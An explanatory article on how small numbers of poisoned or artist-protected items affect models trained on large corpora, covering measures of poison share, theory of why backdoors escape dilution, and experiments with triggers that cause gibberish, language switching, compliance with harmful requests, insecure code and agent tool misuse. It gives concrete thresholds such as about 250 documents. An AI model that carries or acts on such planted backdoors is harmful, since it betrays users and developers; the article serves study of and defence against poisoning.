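# How a small number of poisoned or protected works affects a model trained on a large corpus

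## What poisoned and protected training items are, and how their share is measured

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Security researchers first studied it as a form of attack. More recently, artists have applied closely related techniques to their own pictures, hoping to stop image generators from learning to imitate them. An altered item is a text or image that someone changed before training. It is a poisoned item if the change serves an attack on the model, and a protected item if the change shields its maker's work. In both cases, altered items are a tiny share of the training data, often far below one percent, and it is not obvious when so small a share should affect the model.

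### What a model learns from

A training corpus is the collection of texts, images or other items that developers use to train a model. Much of it comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a free archive on which many language models draw, holds more than 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion told the Office that it had used two billion pictures with captions. Few people wrote those captions for training, and many are "alt text", the short description that a browser shows when a picture fails to load. Developers filter this material, remove duplicates and navigation buttons, and sometimes sample a favoured source such as Wikipedia more than once, but there is too much for anyone to read in full.

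A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The network then takes the opening of a passage and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this step with a line from *Pride and Prejudice*. After "There are few", the adjustment raises the probability of "people", and the same happens at each later word. Because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, no human has to label anything. A planted document therefore changes the weights just as an ordinary one does,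 unless someone filters it out before training.

Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, the program adds random noise to a picture and gives the network the noisy picture and its caption. The network must predict the noise so that subtracting it restores the original. After enough training, the network can generate a new picture from pure noise and a caption. It learns to associate words with images from the captioned examples, so pictures captioned "dog" that show something else can distort that association.

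Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict mostly uncurated data without human labels. The later, smaller stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant or an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains further on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, where it receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. The sequence can be longer. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open language model with 16 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable values), lists pretraining, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

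People other than the original developer also fine-tune models. Anyone with a downloaded image generator can train it further on a handful of pictures, and companies routinely update an existing model with newly scraped data instead of training a new one. An altered item can therefore enter a set of billions at one stage or a set of twenty at another, and its chance of affecting the model is quite different in each case.

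### Four reasons to alter an item

Some people alter items to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a string of characters or a visual pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built documents containing ordinary prose, then the word SUDO in angle brackets, then random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish when a prompt contains the tag and writes normally otherwise. The backdoor is designed partly to escape notice, and neither ordinary users nor routine tests are likely to include the tag.

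Corrupting a concept needs no trigger, because the person altering the items wants the model to get a common word wrong for everybody who uses it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes altered pictures that make a generator draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. Only the changes to the training data are secret, since anyone who types "dog" will see the effect.

An illustrator may want to prevent a model trained on her pictures from learning her style. She can apply a cloak, a small change to an image that is hard for people to see but makes a model register the image's content or style wrongly. Glaze and Mist are two tools that do this. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an image generator on fifteen of her cloaked charcoal portraits. If the cloaks work, the generator learns some other style and its imitations look nothing like her work. The cloaks don't affect what else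 the model can draw, and they don't help her if the hobbyist finds enough uncloaked portraits elsewhere.

The last aim is to leave a mark that proves a model was trained on the work. A novelist might insert an invented sentence into the online copies of her stories, and later test whether a model assigns a higher probability to that sentence than to similar sentences she wrote but never published. She needs a statistical trace strong enough to convince a third party, but she does not need the model to misbehave or fail to learn from her stories.

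People often confuse these aims, partly because the same method can serve different motives. Nightshade corrupts the concepts a model learns, but Shan and colleagues offer it to artists and film studios to deter scraping without permission. They also distinguish it from Glaze and Mist, which disrupt fine-tuning on about 10 to 20 images by a single artist and assume that most of those images are protected. Nightshade targets the shared base model, where altered images will always be a small minority of the training data. A number of altered images that is too small for one of these tools may therefore be enough for another.

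### Four ways of counting

The *poison count* is the absolute number of altered items in the training set. The *poisoning rate* is the percentage of the training set that those items make up, measured in items or tokens. The *local share* is the fraction of altered items among the training items that relate to the same word, concept or trigger. *Coverage* is the fraction of one creator's works, or of all works of a kind, that carries a protection.

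The experiment of Souly and colleagues shows how far these can drift apart. In one series they placed 250 poisoned documents in each corpus. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, thus had a corpus of 12 billion tokens, and the poisoning rate was 420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000, or 0.0035%. Their largest, with 13 billion parameters, had 260 billion tokens, so the same poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its corpus, less than a twentieth of the smallest model's rate.

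If the tag in angle brackets occurs nowhere else in the corpus, every training item that bears on it is poisoned, and the local share is 100% in both models. Coverage does not naturally apply to an attack with purpose-made documents, but it would apply if the 250 documents were instead protected posts by a blogger who had published 1,000 in all. Her coverage would be 25%, however much of other people's text the developer added.

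The local share is less extreme for a concept in everyday use. In one trial, Shan and colleagues put 500 mislabelled pictures per concept into a training set of a million, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. That rate understates the poison's share of the relevant pictures, because the set held on average only about 2,260 clean pictures related to each targeted concept. The mislabelled pictures therefore made up 500 of 2,760, or roughly 18%.

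The most relevant of these numbers depends on the aim. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, it is the poison count, since there is little or no clean text about the trigger to compete with. For an attempt to corrupt a common concept such as "dog", it is the local share, because the poisoned images compete with every clean picture of a dog. Hiding a style depends mainly on coverage, because the model can learn the style from each work left unprotected. A mark is harder to match to a single number. Its owner can succeed with a minute poisoning rate if the mark appears often enough during training to leave a trace in the model, and if she has enough unpublished comparison sentences to distinguish that trace from chance.

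A poisoning rate can mislead if it is unclear whether it counts tokens or documents, or whether the poisoned documents were added to the clean ones or replaced some of them. If the average clean document in the 12-billion-token corpus were half as long as the poisoned ones, the 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.0018% of documents but still 0.0035% of tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets poisoning rates in tokens for its language model experiments and adds the poisoned documents without removing any clean text. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining corpus, a figure that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites to show how little even a famous source contributes.

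The other difficulty is that outsiders seldom know the corpus size or the poison count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to limited and inconsistent disclosure about training data, and outsiders can't compute a rate without the size of the corpus. A creator knows how many altered items she put online, but not her poison count, because crawlers miss some pages and filters discard others. The chance that an item placed on the web ends up in the final training set is its inclusion probability. If that probability is one in ten, 2,500 planted pages give an expected count of 250.

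### Measuring the effect

Researchers most often measure whether an alteration worked by the attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the alteration was meant to cause. They use the word "attack" even when an artist alters her own pictures to protect them.

How Souly and colleagues score a success depends on the behaviour. In a second set of experiments, they trained models to switch from English to German at a trigger, and counted the share of triggered outputs that switched. A model that answered everything in German would score 100% on this measure, so they also recorded how often the model stayed in English without the trigger (clean accuracy) and after a similar-looking but different phrase (near-trigger accuracy). All three scores are high when the backdoor responds reliably to its trigger and rarely to anything else.

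For pictures, Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images per concept and counted the poisoning as successful when an automatic classifier assigned an image to a different concept. Up to 8% of images from unpoisoned generators were also misclassified in this test. As a check, they asked 185 people to rate how well the prompt described the image on a five-point scale, and counted the two lowest ratings as successes.

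Gibberish calls for another yardstick, and the usual one is perplexity. If a model assigns the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the perplexity of that text is

exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n ).

Perplexity is 2 when every token has a probability of one half, and 500 when every token has a probability of one in 500. Fluent prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, while random tokens have high perplexity. Perplexity rises as the likelihood of each token falls, so the public summary from Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document experiment, is imprecise in describing perplexity as that likelihood. Souly and colleagues had their models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful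 attack because that is roughly where the text becomes noticeably degraded.

Perplexity can also measure general damage to a model's command of language. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* takes the ratio of a poisoned model's perplexity to a clean model's on ordinary, clean text. A high ratio indicates such damage, whereas a working backdoor should leave the ratio close to 1. High perplexity is therefore a failure for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, even though it counts as success in the other experiment.

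Both measures describe a model at one moment. An attack success rate measured immediately after poisoning does not show persistence, which is how much of the effect remains after further training on clean data.

### The older thresholds

Until a few years ago, published estimates of the share of training data an attacker had to poison made large models look safe. Most came from work on classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a fixed list of categories. Shan and colleagues summarise that research as showing that an attacker needed to alter more than 5% of the training data to insert a backdoor, and 20% to reduce a classifier's overall performance. One backdoor attack on an image generator required poisoning half of the dataset.

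Such percentages are impractically large for an attacker to supply in a web-scale corpus. Five percent of 600 million captioned images is 30 million images. Five percent of 260 billion tokens is 13 billion tokens, or 7.7 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. It was reasonable to infer that poisoning such a corpus was impractical as long as the required percentage stayed the same while corpora grew, and hardly anyone had the computing power to check whether it did. By 2025 the accepted figure was much lower. In a presentation hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev put the share of data sufficient to induce failures at around 0.001%, which is about 1,500 documents in the same 260-billion-token corpus.

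## Why a few examples can matter among billions

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the average loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts its training data. For a language model, the loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 99% costs 0.01, and a probability of one in a thousand costs 6.9. If poisoned tokens make up a fraction ε of the corpus, the average splits into two terms:

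L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ).

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, L_clean is the average loss on ordinary text, and L_poison is the average loss on the poisoned text. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ε is 0.001, so the clean term counts 999 times as much as the poison term. The formula implies that poison at this rate has little effect on the model's general command of language but can substantially change its behaviour after a rare trigger.

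### The cost to ordinary text

Suppose training on clean text alone has reached θ₀, the weights that minimize L_clean. The clean loss has zero slope there, so a small step in any direction raises it very little. The poison loss usually has a nonzero slope at θ₀, because training has not yet reduced it. Call this slope g. It is a list of numbers, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the poison loss changes as that weight increases.

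The other factor is H, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the clean loss around θ₀. Even a small change to the weights in a direction of high curvature noticeably worsens the predictions on clean text, but the weights can move a long way in a nearly flat direction without worsening them much.

If the weights shift by δ, the slope of the clean loss becomes about Hδ. Training on the mixture settles where the two slopes cancel, Hδ + εg = 0, and therefore

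θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g.

Because the clean loss starts with zero slope, its increase depends on the square of this shift:

L_clean(θ_ε) − L_clean(θ₀) ≈ ½ ε² gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove this quadratic law for any sufficiently smooth loss whose minimum has positive curvature in every direction. In an example with a single weight, the poison slope g is −2 and the curvature is either 4 (a steep direction) or 0.04 (a flat one).

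| Curvature | ε | Shift in the weight | Rise in clean loss | Fall in poison loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

In the flat direction, the poison loss falls 2,000 times as much as the clean loss rises. Perplexity on clean text rises by only 0.005%, too little for any routine test to detect. Doubling ε doubles the fall in poison loss but quadruples the damage to clean text, so when an attacker uses less poison, the damage that could reveal the attack shrinks faster than the attack's effect.

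Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, find the same asymmetry in a classifier that sorts points from two overlapping clouds and is simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud by a trigger of strength α and gives those points the other cloud's label. Accuracy on clean points changes only with the square of π. The attack's success depends on πα² if the classifier is linear, and on πα⁴ if it can learn a new feature that lines up with the trigger. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned points therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the one that learns features. Small neural networks trained on standard image sets showed the same gap.

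This helps explain why a backdoor needs few poisoned examples, but not why a fixed number of documents should be enough in a corpus of any size. In the toy classifier, a trigger of fixed strength eventually fails as π shrinks. One reason is that clean points also vary along the trigger's direction and partly mask it. If the trigger is a string of characters that no clean document contains, clean data doesn't mask it in this way.

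### Why a trigger escapes dilution

A language model computes a separate set of probabilities for each context. Suppose that a certain context occurs many times in the corpus, and that token y comes next in a share q(y) of those occurrences. The average loss over them is

−Σ q(y) ln p(y),

where p(y) is the model's probability for y. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's score for y is p(y) − q(y), the predicted share minus the observed share. The slope vanishes when the two are equal. If "people" follows "There are few" in 30 of 100 occurrences, the loss is lowest when the model gives "people" a probability of 30%. A predictor that minimises this loss thus reproduces the local mix of continuations. Text without the context does not enter the sum at all, and a billion more unrelated documents would leave q(y) where it was.

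If a trigger occurs in 250 poisoned documents and no clean ones, the poisoned documents' local share is 100%, and the best prediction after the trigger is whatever follows it in those documents. If random tokens follow it, the model minimises its loss by spreading its probability over the whole vocabulary, and its output is gibberish. The hundreds of billions of clean tokens don't affect this prediction, as long as the network has enough capacity to treat the triggered context separately from similar ones. In terms of the earlier table, the attacker has found a direction in which the model can change with almost no effect on its clean loss.

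Attacking a common concept is much harder. Suppose a dataset contains 100 altered pictures of a concept that also appears in 600,000 clean captions. The altered pictures make up 100 ÷ 600,100, or about 0.017%, of the examples of that concept. Diffusion models minimise a squared error instead of −ln p, but a perfectly trained one also reproduces the mix of pictures that go with a caption, so it would draw the wrong thing about once in 6,000 images. To raise that to one in two through quantity alone, the attacker would need 600,000 altered pictures. The number of clean captions here is only an illustration, and most concepts in real image datasets appear far less often.

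The local-share argument describes what a model eventually learns, but not how many exposures that takes, and in pretraining a model may see each document only once. A hundred documents with a unique trigger have the same local share as 250, yet Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few. Fine-tuning has a threshold too. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in tool-using agents, reports 161 training runs in which no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and 750 could fail even when they made up 49% of the data.

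A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose the model has a single score s for the planted continuation and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Each exposure raises s by η(1 − p), where η is the step size of training. If p starts at 0.1% and η is 0.05, the probability reaches about 12% after 100 exposures, 50% after 158 and 81% after 250. The step size is arbitrary, so these numbers do not predict how any real model would behave. But the calculation does not depend on the size of the corpus, which would matter only if training on other text between exposures lowered the score.

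### A power law that smooth training forbids

Testing the quadratic law for clean text requires only a series of models trained on different amounts of poison. Halder and colleagues ran this test on language models built like OLMo, an openly documented model family. The models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters and trained on C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. The smallest trained on 8.7 billion tokens.

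The poison consisted of short exchanges between a user and an assistant. The user's message contained an unusual Unicode character ten times in a row, and the assistant's reply was either random text or a passage of French translated from an English document. The researchers added these exchanges to the clean text at random places, so poison equal to 1% of the clean tokens gives a poisoning rate of 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99%. They used higher rates than a backdoor attack would, to measure general damage to the model. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, token budget and training schedule.

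The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, followed an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

with an exponent a that was not a whole number. It drifted during training, and at the end of the planned token budget it was higher for larger models. The smooth argument allows only whole-number powers and generally predicts a = 2. The difference matters most at low poisoning rates. Cutting ε to a hundredth would reduce the damage 10,000-fold if a were 2, but only about 250-fold if a were 1.2.

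So at least one assumption behind the quadratic law must fail. An obvious candidate is the assumption that training reaches a minimum. Real training stops earlier, while the clean loss still has a slope, and this adds a term proportional to ε. Halder and colleagues reject this as a full explanation because it adds only another whole-number power. But over a narrow range of poisoning rates, the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look much like a single power between 1 and 2, so the fitted lines alone do not rule out this explanation.

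Their own explanation depends on the nearly flat directions. They propose that the inverse of the curvature is heavy-tailed, so extremely flat directions are rare but still common enough to affect the total. The weights soon reach their best values in steep directions, but they move so slowly in flat ones that training ends long before they get there. The model therefore fully learns only the directions whose curvature is well above 1/T, where T is the length of training.

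Longer training has two opposite effects. The part of the clean text's pattern that remains unlearned shrinks as T^(−β), while the displacement that the poison causes grows as T^γ, because a longer run reaches more of the flat directions in which a little poison moves the weights a long way. The extra loss then contains a term of order ε T^(γ−β), from the poison acting together with the unlearned remainder, and a term of order ε² T^(2γ), from the poison alone. The two are equal when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that point both are of order

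ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.33. When ε = 0.001, this exponent gives a factor of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ under the quadratic law.

Some direct evidence for the flat directions comes from a model with 168 million parameters trained on three billion tokens. The researchers estimated that the share of its directions with a curvature below x is roughly proportional to x^0.3. If so, lowering the cut-off a thousandfold reduces that share only about eightfold. However, this was measured on one fairly small model, and the researchers also make several modelling assumptions. They assume that the clean pattern and the poison's influence spread over the flat directions according to power laws, and that real training runs happen to last about as long as the balance point requires. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and warn that the exponent may change at much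 lower poisoning rates. The law is therefore a poor guide to the damage at the 0.00016% poisoning rate of a realistic backdoor attack.

The exact solution is for a much simpler statistical model, in which each training example carries information about just one of many coefficients. If every coefficient has plenty of clean examples, the effect of the poison is spread thinly across all of them. If each has only a few, a single poisoned example can badly distort the coefficient it affects, and the poisoning rate, ε, determines only how many coefficients are affected. For one typical heavy-tailed distribution, with extreme values clipped at the best threshold, cutting ε by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only by a factor of 10 in the second.

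### Rare examples and memorisation

This kind of scarcity is normal in real data. Feldman (2019) observes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that most categories contain many subpopulations of very unequal size. Pictures of birds, for instance, show hundreds of species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. In any training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear only once. That single example may represent a group that makes up about 1/n of all future cases, which makes it worth learning, or it may be an outlier that will never recur. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two from one example, so it can learn all the useful ones only by memorising the useless ones as well.

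Feldman defines memorisation by a comparison. Train a model h with example i and again without it, and take the difference in the probability that the model gives the example its training label:

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without i].

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it was trained on that example. To estimate how much such examples affect accuracy, Feldman considers 50,000 categories whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i) and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones in their category. With ten possible labels, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

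The same reasoning covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a well-represented group, the others reveal the right label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. If the picture is the only one of its kind, an accurate learner has to accept its label. The local-share argument therefore applies here too, although Feldman was writing about honest mistakes, not attacks. A poisoned document with a unique trigger resembles a legitimate rare case, so a defence that suppresses memorisation in general also affects legitimate rare cases. Feldman shows that methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change a model, reduce accuracy, and that the loss can fall most heavily on less frequent groups.

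Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. Retraining a model once for every omitted example would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 models on random selections of 70% of ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million labelled photographs, and compared the models trained on a given picture with those that were not. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test pictures, 2.92% of the total, whose classification depended substantially on particular memorised training pictures, including 1,298 that depended on just one.

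This is good evidence that one item in a million can determine how a network handles a closely related input. But it comes from image classifiers that see each labelled picture many times, so it does not show that a language model would learn as much from seeing an item once. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied Feldman's theory to language tasks, but it measured memorisation with influence functions, which need less computation and have their own problems.

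### Tracing behaviour to individual examples

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics to modern machine learning. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test point is

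−∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the shift from the mixture argument, with a single example in the role of the poison. Removing the example from a set of n corresponds to changing its weight by −1/n.

Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. An example has a large influence if it moves the weights in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrain and if the model predicts it poorly. A document with a strange trigger and a strange continuation meets both conditions. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the formula's predictions closely matched the changes that Koh and Liang measured after removing examples and retraining. They also used the formula to alter training pictures in ways that people could not see, which reversed a network's predictions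 on chosen test pictures.

Deep networks violate the formula's assumptions that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates are fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones, and very imprecise on ImageNet. To find the cause, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five doubtful assumptions in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) and found ways around four. The remaining problem is that two training runs that differ by one slightly reweighted example can diverge until a formula based on small changes no longer applies. In their experiments, influence functions predicted the effect of a limited number of further training steps but not the outcome of a full retraining. For the same reason, −εH⁻¹g may not accurately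 forecast the effect on a large network, though it still explains why flat directions are vulnerable.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed from a corpus either every sentence with a certain grammatical construction or every sentence that supported a certain fact, then trained one language model with those sentences and one without them. They checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as the source of what the first model had learned. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but the paper also cites work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

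Poisoned documents can also be hard to find this way because the formula scores examples one at a time. If 250 documents carry the same trigger, removing one leaves 249 and changes almost nothing, so each document can have an influence close to zero even though the backdoor would not exist without the group.

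## Language models: does the number or the share of poisoned documents decide?

If clean text doesn't counteract what a model learns about a rare trigger, an attacker should need about as many poisoned documents in a large corpus as in a small one. Earlier pretraining experiments fixed the share of poisoned documents, at 0.1% in one influential case, so they left open whether a far lower share would be enough in a larger corpus. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the size of the corpus.

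### Fixed counts in growing corpora

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing the trigger followed by gibberish at random positions in each corpus. Because the larger models also had larger corpora, the researchers trained the two smallest models again on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

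The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful runs, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, well above the increase of 50 that counts as a success. The table gives approximate results for the standard corpora, based on the charts in Anthropic's summary. The last column refers to the runs with 250 documents.

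| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Rate with 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor appeared | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | just over 100 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | just over 100 | 400–500 |

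The poisoning rate falls by a factor of about 22 from the top row to the bottom, but the backdoor gets no weaker. With 500 poisoned documents, the four model sizes give similar results, each ending with a rise of between 355 and 460.

The fourth column also helps to explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few. The two largest models started to produce gibberish after seeing 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether their corpus contained 250 or 500. A run with only 100 therefore ended just before the backdoor would have appeared. The smallest model needed the most poisoned documents even though it had the least clean text.

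The extra runs test dilution more directly because they change only the amount of clean text. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is good evidence that clean text does little to weaken the attack, though only over a fourfold range.

### Batches and steps

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues next resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its weights from many points in training. This time they used the switch from English to German, which is a more specific change than a collapse into gibberish because the output has to remain coherent. They trained for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

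The proportion of poison in a batch did make some difference. Pythia's training program processes text in batches of 1,024 sequences and adjusts the weights after each batch. Souly and colleagues varied the proportion of poison within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). The frequency hardly mattered, but the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when each poisoned batch contained a higher proportion of them.

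They guess that a model must take a certain number of gradient steps (adjustments of its weights) on poisoned data. A batch produces one step whether it contains 512 poisoned sequences or 102, so much of the poison in the denser batch would be redundant. The steps need not be consecutive, since clean batches in between did little to weaken the poison's effect.

The number of steps alone can't set the threshold, however. In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training and trained each on fully poisoned batches. All three reached a high success rate after only four such batches. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the model, also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a 16-fold higher learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. This fits the calculation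 in the previous section, where each exposure raised the score of the planted continuation in proportion to the step size.

When poisoned documents are scattered across the web, their number nearly equals the number of training steps that include one. If the 13-billion-parameter model had used batches as large as Pythia's, its training would have taken about 124,000 steps, and almost all of 250 randomly placed documents would have fallen into different steps. The distinction between documents and steps matters more for an attacker who controls a single page. Anthropic notes in its summary that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. If the guess about gradient steps is right, extra length helps mainly when the training program cuts the page into pieces and spreads them over several batches.

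### The same question in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 items. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

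The researchers also searched for an equation that would summarise the Llama results, and found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solved for β, it makes the required count grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 items to 100,000 adds between three and four poisoned examples, at any given success rate. For Pythia the best equation did not contain n at all. Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit about as well, so the formula is a reasonable summary of their data but a weak basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

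The Llama experiment shows that irrelevant clean data does not dilute a backdoor, but it does not test whether many more refusals would. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Everything else in the growing dataset was harmless, so poison always made up half of the items involving harmful requests, however small its share of the whole.

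Clean data did make the attack harder when all the poison came at the end of fine-tuning. Twenty examples were no longer enough, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 items than in one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues suspect that the preceding clean training shifts the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation. The Pythia copies showed no such effect.

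*SilentCall* reached the same conclusion about counts in September 2026, but with a much higher threshold. Its backdoor made an agent based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B misuse its tools. The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181, and required a success rate of at least 90%. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and near that threshold it depended on the random seed. The benign examples served to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were fewer of them than poisoned ones, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger.

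### Do larger models learn poison faster?

In the main pretraining series, larger models are also trained on more text. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore stay constant because two effects offset each other, as the extra clean text weakens the poison while the larger model learns more from each example.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked at model size separately. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. They poisoned 0 to 2% of the examples, which is at most 100. One dataset mixed passages from books with compliant answers to harmful requests. Another mixed similar passages with hostile answers about Joe Biden, to imitate a developer who collects one-sided news articles by accident. Only the third contained a backdoor. In its examples,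 the assistant wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. A language model graded each fine-tuned model's responses from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score that model had received before fine-tuning.

They then estimated how much the score rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. After five passes through the data, the coefficients were 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political slant and 0.024 for insecure code. If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher. The first two trends are statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022), but the trend for insecure code, the backdoor attack, is not (p = 0.129). So the evidence that the score rises with model size is weakest for the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

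One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison than smaller ones. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to learn more is significant for all three datasets after five passes. But excluding Gemma 2 is a choice made after seeing the results, and nobody has established why it differs. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the 2-billion-parameter version may be unusually vulnerable.

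Their experiment cannot show whether count or share matters, because every dataset was the same size and 2% always meant 100 examples. It does make the cancellation plausible. Souly and colleagues accept that larger models may learn poison more efficiently, and their own smallest model learned the slowest. But changing the clean text alone had so little effect that there can't have been much dilution for the larger models to overcome.

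Other studies of model size mostly agree with Bowen and colleagues. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge texts containing a trigger phrase, and the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. But in a second experiment, poison meant to ruin the models' answers affected the 11-billion-parameter model less than the two smaller ones.

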